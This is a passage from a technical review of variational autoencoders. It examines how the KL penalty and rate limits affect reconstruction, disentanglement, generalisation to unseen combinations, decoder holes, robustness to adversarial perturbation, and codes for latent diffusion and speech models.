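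A tighter limit improved detection because it can make the model replace the diseased region with healthy-looking tissue, which then differs from the input. A model that reconstructs the region accurately leaves no difference to detect. The benefit did not appear in a simpler check on real patients, where all the models distinguished 50 patients from 50 healthy people about equally well.

The final value of β does not fully determine how well a model reconstructs new inputs. When Senellart and colleagues repeatedly raised β from 0 to 50 during training, the reconstruction error was 1.22, compared with 1.26 when β stayed at 50, and detection was just as good.

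Evidence from large image models is less clear. In *Improving the Diffusability of Autoencoders* (2025), Skorokhodov, Girish and colleagues fine-tuned the autoencoder of the image generator Flux with eight KL weights from 0 to 0.1. They trained on their own image collection and measured the peak signal-to-noise ratio of reconstructions of 512 images from ImageNet, a separate collection of photographs. A higher ratio is better, and a 10-decibel increase means a tenfold reduction in squared error.

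Skorokhodov and colleagues conclude that a stronger penalty inevitably harms reconstruction, but their results do not follow a smooth trend. The reconstruction score was 29.97 decibels without a penalty and 30.22 with a weight of 10⁻⁴. It was only 19.66 at 10⁻⁶ and 10.82 at 10⁻², which suggests that those two runs failed. Apart from these apparent failures, weights up to 10⁻³ made little difference, and the largest, 0.1, clearly harmed reconstruction (23.72). The gain at 10⁻⁴ is about 6% less squared error, too small to count as a benefit when the other results vary so much.

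Concern about reconstruction is also why the weight is so close to zero in most latent diffusion models, according to *Taming Sampling Perturbations with Variance Expansion Loss for Latent Diffusion Models*.

*Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (Scardecchia and Yang, 2026) fine-tuned the same Flux autoencoder on videos of robots handling objects, then trained a second network to predict future frames from its codes. It compared a KL penalty with a weight of 10⁻⁶ to no penalty. On videos from outside the training distribution, the penalty raised the squared pixel error of the predicted frames from 0.0318 to 0.0364, but improved two measures of visual similarity. When the paper also trained the codes to be predictable over time, the penalty lowered the pixel error from 0.0266 to 0.0253. Each result comes from one training run, and the errors include the second network's mistakes in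 predicting the codes, so the results are weak evidence about reconstruction.

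## Do tightly limited models cope better with new combinations and new tasks?

On the tetromino checkerboard, unseen combinations of factors were about as hard to reconstruct as other unseen images at the same distance from the training data. Advocates of β-VAEs expected a tight limit on latent information to make such combinations easier. They argued that it produces a *disentangled* code, in which each coordinate follows one factor, such as colour, and hardly responds to the others. A model with such a code should handle new combinations of familiar values.

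This argument fails if a tight limit does not disentangle the code, or if a disentangled code does not transfer. The limit could also help for a different reason, such as removing distracting detail. Many experiments change the limit and the disentanglement together, so we can't tell from them which of these possibilities is true.

### How a limit could separate the factors

Burgess and colleagues argue that a tight limit favours similar codes for similar images, and that giving each new factor its own coordinate achieves this without disturbing the others. This preference alone would not stop the model from rotating the code so that every coordinate mixed several factors. The noise discourages such mixing because the encoder sets it separately for each coordinate, so it can send one factor precisely and another roughly only if they occupy different coordinates.

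The Gaussian example shows how strong this preference is. With v = 0.1 and β = 5, the best noise variance in the code is 0.125 for the direction with variance 4, and 0.5 for the direction with variance 1. The corresponding precisions (one divided by the variance) are 8 and 2. Suppose we rotate these two coordinates by 45 degrees, so that each carries an equal mix of both directions, and let the decoder undo the rotation. The best the encoder can do is then a precision of 5 in each coordinate. This compromise raises D + βR by

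(β/2) × ln[(5 × 5) / (8 × 2)] = 0.22 β

The increase is 0.22 nats at β = 1 and 1.1 nats at β = 5, so a higher β strengthens the preference for separate coordinates. But if both directions had the same variance, rotating the code would cause no increase at any β. Horizontal and vertical position carried equal amounts of information in the experiment with known factors, so this argument doesn't explain why the full VAE still encoded each in its own coordinate.

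Locatello and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that purely unsupervised learning of disentangled codes is impossible, as Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues (2020) summarise the result in *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings*. For example, a rotated standard Gaussian is still a standard Gaussian, so the original and rotated codes generate the same images with the same probabilities, and no number of images can reveal which code is disentangled.

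Something else has to favour one code over the others. This can be an assumption in the model, such as independent noise in each coordinate, or extra information about the data. For example, training on pairs of images that differ in only one factor, a form of *weak supervision*, can disentangle a code without a high β.

A code can also keep its coordinates separate after the limit loosens, as in the earlier experiments that raised the permitted rate during training.

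### DARLA and the case for transfer

*Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2016) made an early version of the claim, using VAEs trained on data with some combinations missing. In *DARLA*, Higgins, Pal and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards.

One example is an agent that should pick up oranges and avoid apples. In training, oranges appear only in blue rooms and apples only in red ones. If the latent code mixes fruit with room, the agent may fail when the rooms are swapped. If fruit and room have separate coordinates, the agent can ignore the room, but the rewards don't force it to, because in training the room predicts the reward as well as the fruit does.

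In DARLA, a β-VAE first learned a code from images of the environment. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained an agent to act on its codes. They tested the agent in a changed environment without further training.

In a three-dimensional game, the agent gained a point for each can or balloon it collected and lost one for each hat or cake. During training, balloons and cakes appeared in a green room and a pink room, but cans and hats appeared only in the green room. In the test, cans and hats appeared in the pink room. In the other experiments, the agent controlled a robot arm that had to reach for an object. It learned in simulation and was tested either in a changed simulation or on a real arm.

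| Test | New to the agent | β (tight / loose) | Coordinates used out of 32 (tight / loose) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game | Cans and hats in the pink room | 1 / 0.1 | 20 / 32 |
| Simulated arm | Camera positions and object colours | 175 / 1 | 8 / 32 |
| Real arm | Real camera images | 175 / 1 | 8 / 32 |

The β values for the game and the arm are not comparable because the game used a different reconstruction loss. With a pixel loss, any β high enough to disentangle the code made the objects disappear from the reconstructions, so Higgins and colleagues compared images by another network's features instead.

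In most tests, agents with the tight code earned significantly more reward than agents with the loose code or the code of an ordinary autoencoder. The paper reports a median improvement over standard agents of 2.7 times in its conclusion but 270.3% in its introduction, which would be 3.7 times. With one learning algorithm, letting the encoder keep learning alongside the agent made transfer worse in every task, but an agent with a different algorithm still did very well.

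Higgins and colleagues also trained game models with a range of β values and found a correlation of 0.6 between disentanglement and reward in the test. To measure disentanglement, they trained a linear classifier to recognise rooms and objects from the code, using only some room-object combinations, and scored it on the rest. The score and the reward therefore both measure transfer to new combinations, so we should expect them to correlate, and the result is weaker evidence than it seems.

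The experiment also can't separate the effect of disentanglement from that of the limit, since β changed both. The encoder had seen every object in both rooms before the agent began to learn, so cans in the pink room were new only to the part of the agent that chose actions.

### Combinations that the whole model has never seen

In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) withheld combinations from the VAE itself. They used 3dShapes and dSprites. The dSprites images are the white shapes on a black background that Burgess and colleagues used in their experiments. The tests on dSprites differed in how much was missing from the training data.

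| Test | Missing from training | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Single combination | Small ellipses in one corner, within one range of angles | All models succeeded |
| Range of combinations | All squares in the right half of the image | All models failed |
| Extrapolation | All shapes in the right half of the image | All models failed |

The models tested were VAEs with β = 1, 8 and 12, and FactorVAEs, which penalise statistical dependence between coordinates. Disentanglement varied widely, but it affected only the kind of error a model made, not which tests it passed. Given a square on the right, models with entangled codes tended to draw a blob in the correct place. Models with more disentangled codes drew the most similar shape that had appeared there in training.

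Tightening the limit itself did not help either. Reconstruction was generally better at lower β, for both training and test images. At β = 12, models often turned small ellipses into circles, even though all models passed the single-combination test. Montero and colleagues left out β = 16 because its reconstruction error was too large. They report only the most disentangled of three runs for each setting, so small differences between settings mean little. However, this choice should have favoured disentanglement if it helped.

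The models seem to interpolate between similar images more than they recombine factors. On 3dShapes, the training data had no oblong objects in colours from cyan to magenta. The models' occasional successes came when the missing colour was close to one that oblongs had in training. They did better with cyan, which is close to green, than with magenta.

Training on reconstruction alone might not be enough for a model to learn how factors combine, so Montero and colleagues also designed a task that requires it. The model receives two images and an instruction such as "shape", and must redraw the first image with the shape from the second. Models with β = 1 solved this task and learned disentangled codes, with disentanglement scores of 0.71 to 0.96. Models with higher β, which limits latent information more tightly, could not solve it at all.

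Even so, these models failed on the harder tests. With a range of combinations missing, the average negative log-likelihood of the correct image rose from 50 on training data to 346 on test data. For extrapolation, it rose from 32 to 19,139. With a single combination missing, it fell from 37 to 14.

### Encoder errors and decoder errors

A model may reconstruct an unseen combination wrongly because the encoder gives it the wrong code or because the decoder produces the wrong image from the right code. To test the decoder alone, Montero and colleagues trained one that received the true factors as its code. It reached a lower reconstruction loss than the full models, but even with this perfectly disentangled code it failed to produce the combinations missing from training.

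Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Lost in Latent Space*, turned to the encoder. They used the redrawing task to obtain highly disentangled codes, typically with scores above 0.95, and withheld three ranges of combinations:

- squares in the right half of dSprites images
- pill shapes in half of the colours in 3dShapes
- cylinders in part of the vertical range in MPI3D, a set of images of objects in different positions

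The encoders shifted the codes for these combinations towards codes from training. Reconstructions usually had the right position or colour but the wrong shape. The shift was smaller on MPI3D, but the codes were more scattered than those from training.

The later study also tested encoders without training a decoder alongside them. One encoder learned to predict the true factors from labelled images. For the other, the researchers trained a full model on all the data, froze its decoder and retrained the encoder with the combinations missing. Both encoders failed on the missing combinations. Since the encoder and decoder can each fail by themselves, fixing only one would not be enough.

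Reconstruction also depends on which factors the new combinations involve. When the training data never combined certain floor colours with certain wall colours, the models still reconstructed the new rooms correctly. Floor and wall occupy different pixels, so a model can learn each part of the image separately. Shape and position together determine the same pixels, so the model has to learn how they interact. Montero and colleagues conclude that their models learned to associate images with factor values without learning how the factors produce an image.

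This explains some earlier successes. In *Spatial Broadcast Decoder*, Watters, Matthey and colleagues (2019) trained a VAE with a different decoder architecture on images of circles that never appeared in the middle of the image. Its encoder still gave sensible codes to circles in the middle, while a VAE with a standard decoder did not. Montero and colleagues reproduced this result, then added a second shape. When triangles appeared in the middle during training but squares did not, the model failed on squares in the middle.

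Interaction does not always cause failure, though. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) trained models on 3dShapes images in which object size and viewing angle were strongly correlated. The most disentangled models gave sensible codes to unseen pairs of size and angle, and their decoders could draw them. Both factors vary in steps along a scale, which may make gaps between training examples easier to fill than they would be with distinct shapes.

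In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) tested 17 methods with varying amounts of supervision, across more than 2,000 models. They withheld from training some combinations of factor values, some values between those the models saw, and some values outside that range. In the last case, a model might train on small and medium-sized objects and then have to judge the size of large ones. Predictions for unseen values drifted towards the average in the training data, and the models performed worse on more realistic images.

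Their results correlated with disentanglement (0.63), but the methods also differed in other ways, including supervision, so disentanglement may not have caused the better results. A predictor given the true factors as its code generalised well. This suggests that the encoders caused the failure, at least for predicting factors, which needs no decoder.

Classifiers that read VAE codes can have the same problem. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) tested them on new combinations of familiar shapes and sizes, using several hundred VAEs and three datasets. Accuracy was often no better than guessing. Linear classifiers did even worse than neural networks, so the neural networks probably didn't fail because they had learned a false link between shape and size.

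### New tasks with a familiar encoder

The robot study by Dittadi and colleagues shows where disentanglement can help. They simulated a million images of a robot finger and a cube, varying the finger's three joints and the cube's position, rotation and colour. They also took 1,809 photographs of a real version of the setup. They trained 1,080 β-VAEs, with β set to 1, 2 or 4 and codes of 10, 25 or 50 coordinates. Half the models learned from pairs of images that differed in one factor.

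The unsupervised models learned entangled codes, and only this weak supervision produced high disentanglement. On DCI, a common measure of whether each coordinate is useful for predicting only one factor, 29% of the weakly supervised models scored above 99%. This study therefore separates the effect of disentanglement from that of the limit better than DARLA does, although it tests a narrow range of β and compares transfer with disentanglement rather than with β.

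To test transfer, Dittadi and colleagues trained predictors to estimate the joint angles and the cube's position and rotation from the code. They trained the predictors on images with some cube colours and tested them on images with others.

| Test images | Had the encoder seen such images? | Benefit of disentanglement |
|---|---|---|
| Cube colours new to the predictor | Yes | Clear with decision trees, mild with neural networks |
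| Cube colours new to both | No | Small |
| Photographs of the real robot | No | Very small at best |

The difference between the predictors makes sense. The decision trees examine one coordinate at a time, so they benefit when each coordinate holds one factor. A neural network can learn to separate the factors itself if it has enough data.

A different measure, adding noise to the images while training the VAE, significantly improved transfer to new colours and real photographs. It had no effect when the encoder had already been trained on the colours. With this noise, the average error in the cube's position in real photographs was below 5% of the position's range along each axis.

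*On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023), a dissertation that covers the same study, describes the encoder's failures in more detail. When the cube had an unfamiliar colour or the image came from a real camera, encoders sometimes encoded even factors with familiar values incorrectly, regardless of how disentangled their representations were. One VAE with a perfectly disentangled code reconstructed cubes of unfamiliar colours in colours from its training set.

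DARLA's game results fit this pattern, since the encoder had already seen all the objects in both rooms. Its robot-arm results are harder to explain, because agents with the tight code still did better when the encoder was given new object colours or real images. One possible reason is that β was 175 times higher in the tight model, which left only 8 of the 32 coordinates in use. Reaching for an object does not require knowing its colour, so a code with less colour detail could make the agent more robust. This would be a benefit of the limit rather than of disentanglement, like the removal of lighting in the earlier Gaussian example. Neither study tested this effect separately.

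### Work from late 2024 to 2026

Recent work on new combinations has focused more on model structure than on limiting the rate. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) tested models that represent an image as a set of objects, withholding half of the colours of a pill shape and half of the rotations of a heart. Factors interact in both cases. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) uses codes that explicitly pair each property with its value, such as colour with yellow. It also focuses on interacting factors, because existing methods still handle them poorly, and calls the link between disentanglement and generalisation to new combinations unclear.

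D'Alessandro, D'Amato and colleagues (2026) varied the limit directly in GENESIS, a model of human memory that contains two VAEs. They trained one of the VAEs, which encodes coloured handwritten digits, with limits of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 nats. Reconstruction got worse as the limit tightened. At 0 nats, the decoder's internal representations of different examples of the same digit collapsed towards a single prototype.

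The researchers then withheld one digit-colour pair at a time, such as all red 5s, and tested whether the model could generate it. They did this for 50 pairs, and independent classifiers recognised the generated images. However, they ran this test only on the high-capacity model, so it provides no evidence that a tight limit helps.

The result is also weak evidence for learned disentanglement. The decoder received digit and colour as separate labels, alongside a limited code for the remaining detail, so the separation was designed in. To generate a red 5, the researchers combined the two labels with a random code, so the encoder never had to interpret an unseen pair. The gap in the data was also small, since each run removed only one pair in 50, while removing all squares from the right half of dSprites removes about a sixth of the images.

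The other VAE in GENESIS compresses these representations into keys for looking up memories. At each of the five limits, D'Alessandro and colleagues stored between 5 and 200 images and tested whether the model could match an image to its own key. Tighter limits made the matches less accurate. This matching task uses the code in a new way but doesn't test new combinations. It also depends on telling individual images apart, which a tight limit makes harder.

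Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, report that an information bottleneck was necessary for generalisation. Their network was not variational, and its bottleneck limited the number of units in a layer rather than the rate. The network predicted the next step of ten-dimensional time series from three-dimensional systems, and the test included systems absent from training. Without the bottleneck layer, it fitted its training data but failed on the new systems.

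That comparison does not isolate the effect of a narrow bottleneck, because the bottleneck was the only layer that learned by gradient descent, and removing it also removed most of the network's ability to learn a representation. When Rajpal and Goodman varied the bottleneck's width, the prediction error on new systems fell as the layer widened, was lowest at ten units, the same width as the input, and rose only slightly beyond that.

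## What does a decoder do with codes it did not meet in training?

In the tests so far, the code always came from the encoder, even when the image or the task was new. A model that generates or edits images also has to decode codes from other sources. Some are drawn at random from the prior and can fall anywhere the prior has high density. Others come from a second generative model that imitates the encoder's codes with small errors. Noise or an attacker can also alter a code after the encoder produces it, and an attacker will look for the change that does the most damage.

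A tighter limit on latent information spreads the codes for each training image over a wider region and pulls these regions towards the prior. This should help the decoder most with codes drawn from the prior. The argument for a tighter limit is weaker for codes from the other sources, and the best image generators now use almost no KL penalty.

### Why training leaves holes

For a decoder g with Gaussian outputs and N training images, the loss at each code z is the weighted squared error from the memorising-decoder argument. The weights add up to N q(z), where q(z) is the aggregate posterior. Where q(z) is practically zero, the decoder can output anything and barely change the loss, which produces the holes that Rezende and Viola describe. A hole does harm only if the prior is likely to produce codes there. Changing β can only move or widen the posteriors of the training images, so it cannot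 directly fix the decoder's output in a hole.

Suppose a model has two training images and a one-dimensional code, and the codes for the images form clouds centred on 2 and −2, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The prior density is highest at z = 0, but that point is 20 standard deviations from both centres, and the density of training codes there, q(0), is below 10⁻⁸⁶. Training will never sample a code at zero, so the decoder's output there depends entirely on how the network happens to interpolate between its outputs at 2 and −2.

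The rate in this example is 3.81 nats, and exp(−3.81) is 0.022. The prior's mass between 1.8 and 2.2, which is two standard deviations either side of the first cloud's centre, is also roughly 0.022. For any narrow Gaussian cloud in one coordinate, exp(−KL) is close to the prior mass within about two standard deviations of the mean. The two clouds together cover about 4.4% of the prior.

### Counting the patches

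The same reasoning works for a whole training set. With N training images, the mutual information cannot exceed ln N, so the rest of the rate must be aggregate KL:

aggregate KL ≥ R − ln N

To turn this into a coverage figure, imagine that each image owns a patch of the code space, and that its codes follow the prior inside the patch and never leave it. If the patch holds a fraction m of the prior's mass, the density inside is p(z)/m, and the KL divergence is ln(1/m). A rate of R then means m = exp(−R), and N such patches cover at most N exp(−R) of the prior. For the 16,384 images of the sparse tetromino split, this gives:

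| Rate (nats) | Smallest possible aggregate KL (nats) | Largest share of the prior covered |
|---|---|---|
| 9.7 | 0 | 100% |
| 12 | 2.3 | 10% |
| 15 | 5.3 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 10.3 | 0.003% |

Alemi and colleagues' digit model with a rate of 156 nats had an aggregate KL of at least 145 nats on the training images. It generated very poor digits, as one would expect if most draws from the prior fell into holes.

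The bound on the aggregate KL holds for any encoder, but the coverage figures are valid only if all patches are the same size. The rate is an average, so the patches of a few images with very low rates could cover much of the prior while the rest are tiny.

A bigger problem with the argument is that a decoder can work well in regions that no training code occupied. Suppose ten training inputs were enough to learn the linear model from the Gaussian example, with β = 1 and a rate of 3.45 nats. The ten patches would cover at most 32% of the prior, but the decoder applies the same linear rule everywhere, so it would handle the rest just as well. A deep decoder may also interpolate sensibly between patches, and the codes for unseen images may need some of the empty space. Full coverage doesn't guarantee generalisation either. Bozkurt and colleagues' VAE for 100 digits covered nearly all of the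 plotted code space, but with near-copies of its training images.

So the count shows how much of the prior the training data leave unsupervised. What the decoder does there is a matter for experiment.

### Draws from the prior

Huang, Makhzani and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Lossy Compression Rates of Deep Generative Models*, found a way to test a trained decoder and its prior without relying on the encoder. For each test image x they look for the distribution of codes with the best trade-off between rate and squared error, which is proportional to

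p(z) exp(−b ‖x − g(z)‖²)

Here b is the weight on the error. At b = 0, the distribution is the prior, the rate is zero, and the reconstructions are random samples. As b rises, the distribution narrows to codes whose images resemble x. Sweeping b traces a whole rate-distortion curve. The low-rate end depends on what typical samples from the prior look like, and the high-rate end depends on the best code anywhere in the space.

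Huang and colleagues compared VAEs with 2, 10 and 100 latent coordinates on MNIST. Longer codes lowered the distortion at high rates and raised it at low rates. They interpreted the higher distortion at low rates as a sign of holes, which are regions of the latent space that decode to garbage. If holes fill much of the space, it takes many nats just to get near a real digit. In the patch picture, confining a code to the 0.5% of the prior that decodes well takes ln 200 = 5.3 nats, and specifying which digit to draw takes more.

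Two comparisons support this reading. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), whose generator trains on draws from the prior and so has no such holes, did not get worse at low rates when their codes got longer. Adversarial autoencoders, which train the pooled codes to match the prior, did slightly better than VAEs at low rates and slightly worse at high rates. However, the experiment varied the code's length, not the limit on its rate, so it supports the mechanism more than any particular β.

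Log-likelihood, the usual score for generative models, can miss a decoder's failure on unfamiliar codes. Researchers replaced a trained VAE's prior with a mixture that drew from the original only 1% of the time and otherwise from a much wider Gaussian. Nearly all samples became garbage, but the log-likelihood could fall by at most ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats per image. The low-rate end of the rate-distortion curve showed the damage clearly. However, blurring the decoder's output improved the low-rate score, because a blurry image is on average closer to a random digit in squared error.

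### Fitting a second model to the codes

If the prior does not match the codes, one can keep the codes and replace the prior. Dai and Wipf (2019) do this in *Diagnosing and Enhancing VAE Models*, after explaining why the mismatch arises.

Suppose the images have d pixel values but really vary in only r ways. For the tetrominoes, d is 3,072 and r is 5. If training also learns the decoder's noise variance v, then near a good solution the loss behaves like

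½ (d − r) ln v

Halving v therefore saves about ½ × 3,067 × 0.693 = 1,063 nats, provided the reconstructions are accurate enough to justify it. An aggregate KL of a few nats is tiny by comparison, so training keeps improving the reconstructions and does little to correct the distribution of the codes. Holding v at a larger value would prevent this but make the reconstructions blurrier.

Their remedy is to train an ordinary VAE, collect its codes for the training images, and train a second, much smaller VAE on those codes. The codes fill their space, so for the second VAE d equals r and the term above vanishes. To generate an image, they sample from the second VAE's prior, decode the sample into a code, and decode the code into an image. The two VAEs have to be trained separately, because joint training did no better than the first VAE alone. This fits the explanation, since joint training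 would use the extra parameters to reduce the pixel loss.

The table compares the VAE that learns v with the two-stage version. FID is an average over ten runs. "Mismatch" is the distance between the pooled codes and a standard Gaussian, measured by maximum mean discrepancy.

| Dataset | FID, one stage | FID, two stages | Mismatch, one stage | Mismatch, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 54.5 | 12.6 | 2.85 | 0.43 |
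| Fashion-MNIST | 60.0 | 29.3 | 1.37 | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-10 | 76.7 | 72.9 | 1.08 | 0.00 |
| CelebA | 60.5 | 44.4 | 7.42 | 0.29 |

The second stage leaves the image decoder unchanged, so the gains come from giving it better codes. On MNIST, the decoder could already produce good digits, but the prior supplied codes unlike those used to train the decoder. On CIFAR-10, this mismatch disappeared but the FID barely changed, so something other than the prior was limiting sample quality.

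Ghosh, Sajjadi and colleagues (2019) removed the encoder's noise in *From Variational to Deterministic Autoencoders*. They kept the decoder smooth with other kinds of regularisation and fitted a density to the codes after training. Fitting a density this way also improved samples from existing VAEs. A noiseless code has an infinite rate against a Gaussian prior, so good samples do not require a limit on the rate, but the sampled codes must resemble those the decoder was trained on.

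### Codes that an attacker has moved

An attacker can change the image slightly so that the encoder produces a misleading code, or change the code directly, and the two attacks give different results.

Stronger penalties generally help against attacks through the image. *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack* (2019) reports that methods for disentangling codes also make VAEs harder to attack. One of these methods puts extra weight on the total correlation, the part of the aggregate KL that measures statistical dependence between coordinates. Raising β alone is less attractive because it gives poor reconstructions. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders* (2020) argues that the protection comes from the regularisation and does not depend on the data having separable factors.

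The linear example shows where such protection can come from. If an attacker shifts an input by one unit along the weakest direction, the average reconstruction moves by 0.6 at β = 1 and not at all at β = 5. Along the strongest direction, it moves by 0.975 at β = 1 and 0.875 at β = 5. The model at β = 5 is harder to fool because it responds less to its input, and a model with an empty code would be perfectly robust because it would not respond at all. The weaker response also makes reconstruction less accurate.

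*Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) tested this protection with two kinds of attack, one meant to turn the reconstruction into a chosen target image and the other meant only to spoil it. Attacks could still succeed at large β, even though the attacked image's code stayed closer to the original code as β rose. One likely reason is that a tight limit also moves the codes of different images closer together, so a smaller shift is enough to reach the wrong one. If so, distance in the code space is a misleading measure of robustness when β varies.

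*On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space* (2023) found the opposite trend for attacks made directly on the code. With a stronger disentangling penalty, the decoded image deteriorated faster under attack, most clearly on measures of perceptual and structural similarity. That penalty was on total correlation, so the result does not directly test a rate limit. In the linear example, raising β on the full rate makes the decoder slightly flatter, so a fixed-size change to the code alters the image slightly less. It is still unknown whether deep VAEs behave that way under attack.

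### Image generators with almost no KL penalty

Latent diffusion models apply the two-stage idea on a large scale. The second model is a diffusion model, which generates a code by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps. It learns the distribution of the codes, so they need not look Gaussian. *Distribution Matching Variational AutoEncoder* (2025) adds that a large KL weight (β) frequently makes the model collapse, which is another reason these models use tiny KL weights.

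Such a small weight has a cost. *Taming Sampling Perturbations with Variance Expansion Loss for Latent Diffusion Models* works it out for a small code noise σ. The expected squared error is then about

‖x − g(μ)‖² + σ² T

where T adds up the squared sensitivities of every pixel to every coordinate of the code. The second term always rewards a smaller σ, and with hardly any KL penalty to resist it, the noise shrinks to almost nothing. The decoder then trains on a very thin set of codes. A sampling error of 0.01 is routine for a decoder that trained with σ = 0.1, but it is ten standard deviations out for one that trained with σ = 0.001. In a two-dimensional toy problem, the model with the better reconstructions *and* the lower diffusion loss produced clearly worse samples for this reason.

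To fix this, the paper replaces the KL term with a penalty on 1/σ² and adds a separate penalty to stop the codes from spreading out to compensate. This keeps the noise but removes the pull towards a Gaussian. The optimal σ is then proportional to T^(−¼), where T measures the decoder's sensitivity, whereas the logarithm in the KL term makes it proportional to T^(−½). Where T is 16 times larger, σ is half as large under the new penalty and a quarter as large under the old one.

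Another approach is to train the decoder on the codes it will actually receive. *SpeeDiff* trains the autoencoder and the diffusion model together. With joint training alone, the encoder learned codes that were very easy to predict but had lost much of the image, and the FID was 33.95, against 13.02 for the usual two-stage method. Adding a loss that decodes the diffusion model's estimate of each code and compares the result with the original image lowered the FID to 5.79. When the diffusion loss did not update the encoder, the same addition lowered the FID from 14.21 to 11.65.

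### Better reconstructions, worse samples

More informative codes allow better reconstruction but are harder for a diffusion model to learn. *Making Reconstruction FID Predictive of Diffusion Generation FID* (2026) offers a geometric explanation. Codes that lie far apart reconstruct well because the decoder can easily distinguish them. But diffusion models tend to produce codes between nearby training codes, and if the gaps are wide, these new codes may not decode to plausible images. If the encoder's distributions for different images overlap, the in-between codes are more likely to decode to plausible images, but reconstructions are blurrier.

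Yao, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Reconstruction vs. Generation*, measured the trade-off on 256-by-256-pixel ImageNet images. Their autoencoders store 16, 32 or 64 numbers at each position of a 16-by-16 grid. They trained a small and a large diffusion model on each kind of code for the same number of passes through the data. In the "aligned" versions, an extra loss made the codes resemble the features of DINOv2, a network pretrained on images without labels. Below, rFID is the FID of reconstructions and gFID is the FID of generated images.

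| Numbers per position | Aligned | rFID | Signal-to-noise ratio (decibels) | gFID, small generator | gFID, large generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | No | 0.43 | 24.76 | 21.20 | 8.80 |
| 16 | Yes | 0.56 | 24.27 | 19.25 | 8.49 |
| 32 | No | 0.24 | 26.75 | 31.90 | 11.20 |
| 32 | Yes | 0.33 | 25.81 | 19.93 | 8.40 |
| 64 | No | 0.18 | 28.57 | 45.81 | 16.51 |
| 64 | Yes | 0.23 | 28.34 | 29.86 | 13.24 |

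Without alignment, every improvement in reconstruction made the samples worse. But the aligned code with 32 numbers did better than the unaligned code with 16 on all four measures, so the trade-off depends on how the codes are arranged as well as on how much information they hold. The experiment varied the length of the code, and a longer code can carry more information but doesn't have to, so the results don't show how many nats are best.

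Heek, Hoogeboom and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Latents (UL)*, come much closer to answering that. Their encoder outputs a deterministic code, to which they add fixed noise with a standard deviation of about 0.08. A diffusion model trained jointly with the encoder serves as the prior, so its denoising error gives an upper bound on the information in the code. A weight on the decoder's loss, which acts roughly like 1/β, sets the rate. They then freeze the encoder and train a new diffusion model, in small and medium sizes, to generate the codes. The results are for ImageNet at 512 by 512 pixels.

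| Rate (bits per pixel) | rFID | Signal-to-noise ratio (decibels) | gFID, small generator | gFID, medium generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.035 | 0.79 | 25.7 | **1.42** | 1.37 |
| 0.059 | 0.47 | 27.6 | 1.54 | **1.31** |
| 0.083 | 0.36 | 28.9 | 1.77 | 1.38 |
| 0.101 | 0.31 | 29.6 | 2.02 | 1.45 |
| 0.116 | 0.27 | 30.1 | 2.38 | 1.58 |

Reconstruction improves with each loosening of the limit in the table. The small generator does best at the tightest limit tested, so its optimum may be tighter still. The medium generator does best one step looser and loses less at high rates. The best limit therefore depends on how much the generator can learn. It also depends on the decoder, which here is a diffusion model that can invent plausible detail. Heek and colleagues acknowledge that less informative codes may leave more of the work to the decoder.

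These rates are also a counterexample to a naive reading of the patch count. At this resolution, 0.035 bits per pixel is about 9,200 bits per image, or 6,400 nats, while the logarithm of the number of ImageNet training images (roughly 1.28 million) is only 14 nats. The training codes therefore cover a minuscule share of the space under the learned prior, yet the generated images are excellent. The decoder must be handling codes between the training patches well.

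A fixed Gaussian prior did worse in the same framework. It needed a rate of 0.39 bits per dimension to reach an rFID of 0.83, while the diffusion prior reached 0.86 with 0.079 bits. Later fitting a diffusion model to the Gaussian version's codes lowered the measured rate from 0.39 to 0.26, so at least a third of the original rate was mismatch with the prior rather than information. The Gaussian version's gFID was 2.5, compared with 1.4 for the diffusion prior. When the prior fits the codes, a limit in nats can be much tighter for the same reconstruction quality.

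### Other ways to make codes easier to generate

*GuaVAE* (2026) tunes existing autoencoders so that their codes suit a diffusion model. Tuning one of them improved its gFID from 39.31 to 19.30, but lowered the signal-to-noise ratio of its reconstructions from 28.92 to 27.70 decibels. The aligned autoencoder of Yao and colleagues has the same ratio, 27.70, but reached a gFID of 13.85 in the same comparison. Autoencoders with equal pixel accuracy can therefore differ considerably in sample quality.

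Skorokhodov and colleagues added a training penalty that pushes the decoder to turn a shrunken code into a shrunken version of the image. This discourages the encoder from storing important content in the code's finest detail. At the strength they chose, the penalty improved samples and left reconstruction about the same, but a stronger penalty made reconstruction worse.

*Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) departs furthest from a tight limit, because it does not compress the code. Its method uses the features of a frozen, pretrained image network, trains only a decoder on top, and runs diffusion directly on the features. Generation training converged faster than with compressed codes. The paper reports reconstructions at least as good as those of the standard Stable Diffusion autoencoder, but Heek and colleagues put the signal-to-noise ratio of such methods at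 20 decibels or less, with visible differences in fine detail. Like a VAE, the method adds Gaussian noise to the features, so the decoder learns to tolerate small errors in the codes.

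## Can a code taken from one sentence or speaker be reused with another?

When someone copies the intonation of one recording onto another sentence, the encoder produces the code from real speech, so the code resembles those the decoder received in training, but it is now paired with a different sentence. During training, the decoder always received a code together with the text and speaker of the recording it came from, so the code could contain information about both without increasing the distortion.

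Capacitron, the speech model of Battenberg and colleagues, provides the clearest measurements of how well a code can be reused. It uses a self-adjusting multiplier to hold the rate below a limit C. The choice of C trades *precision*, how closely the output follows the reference recording, against *generality*, how well the code works with other text.

### One speaker, four limits

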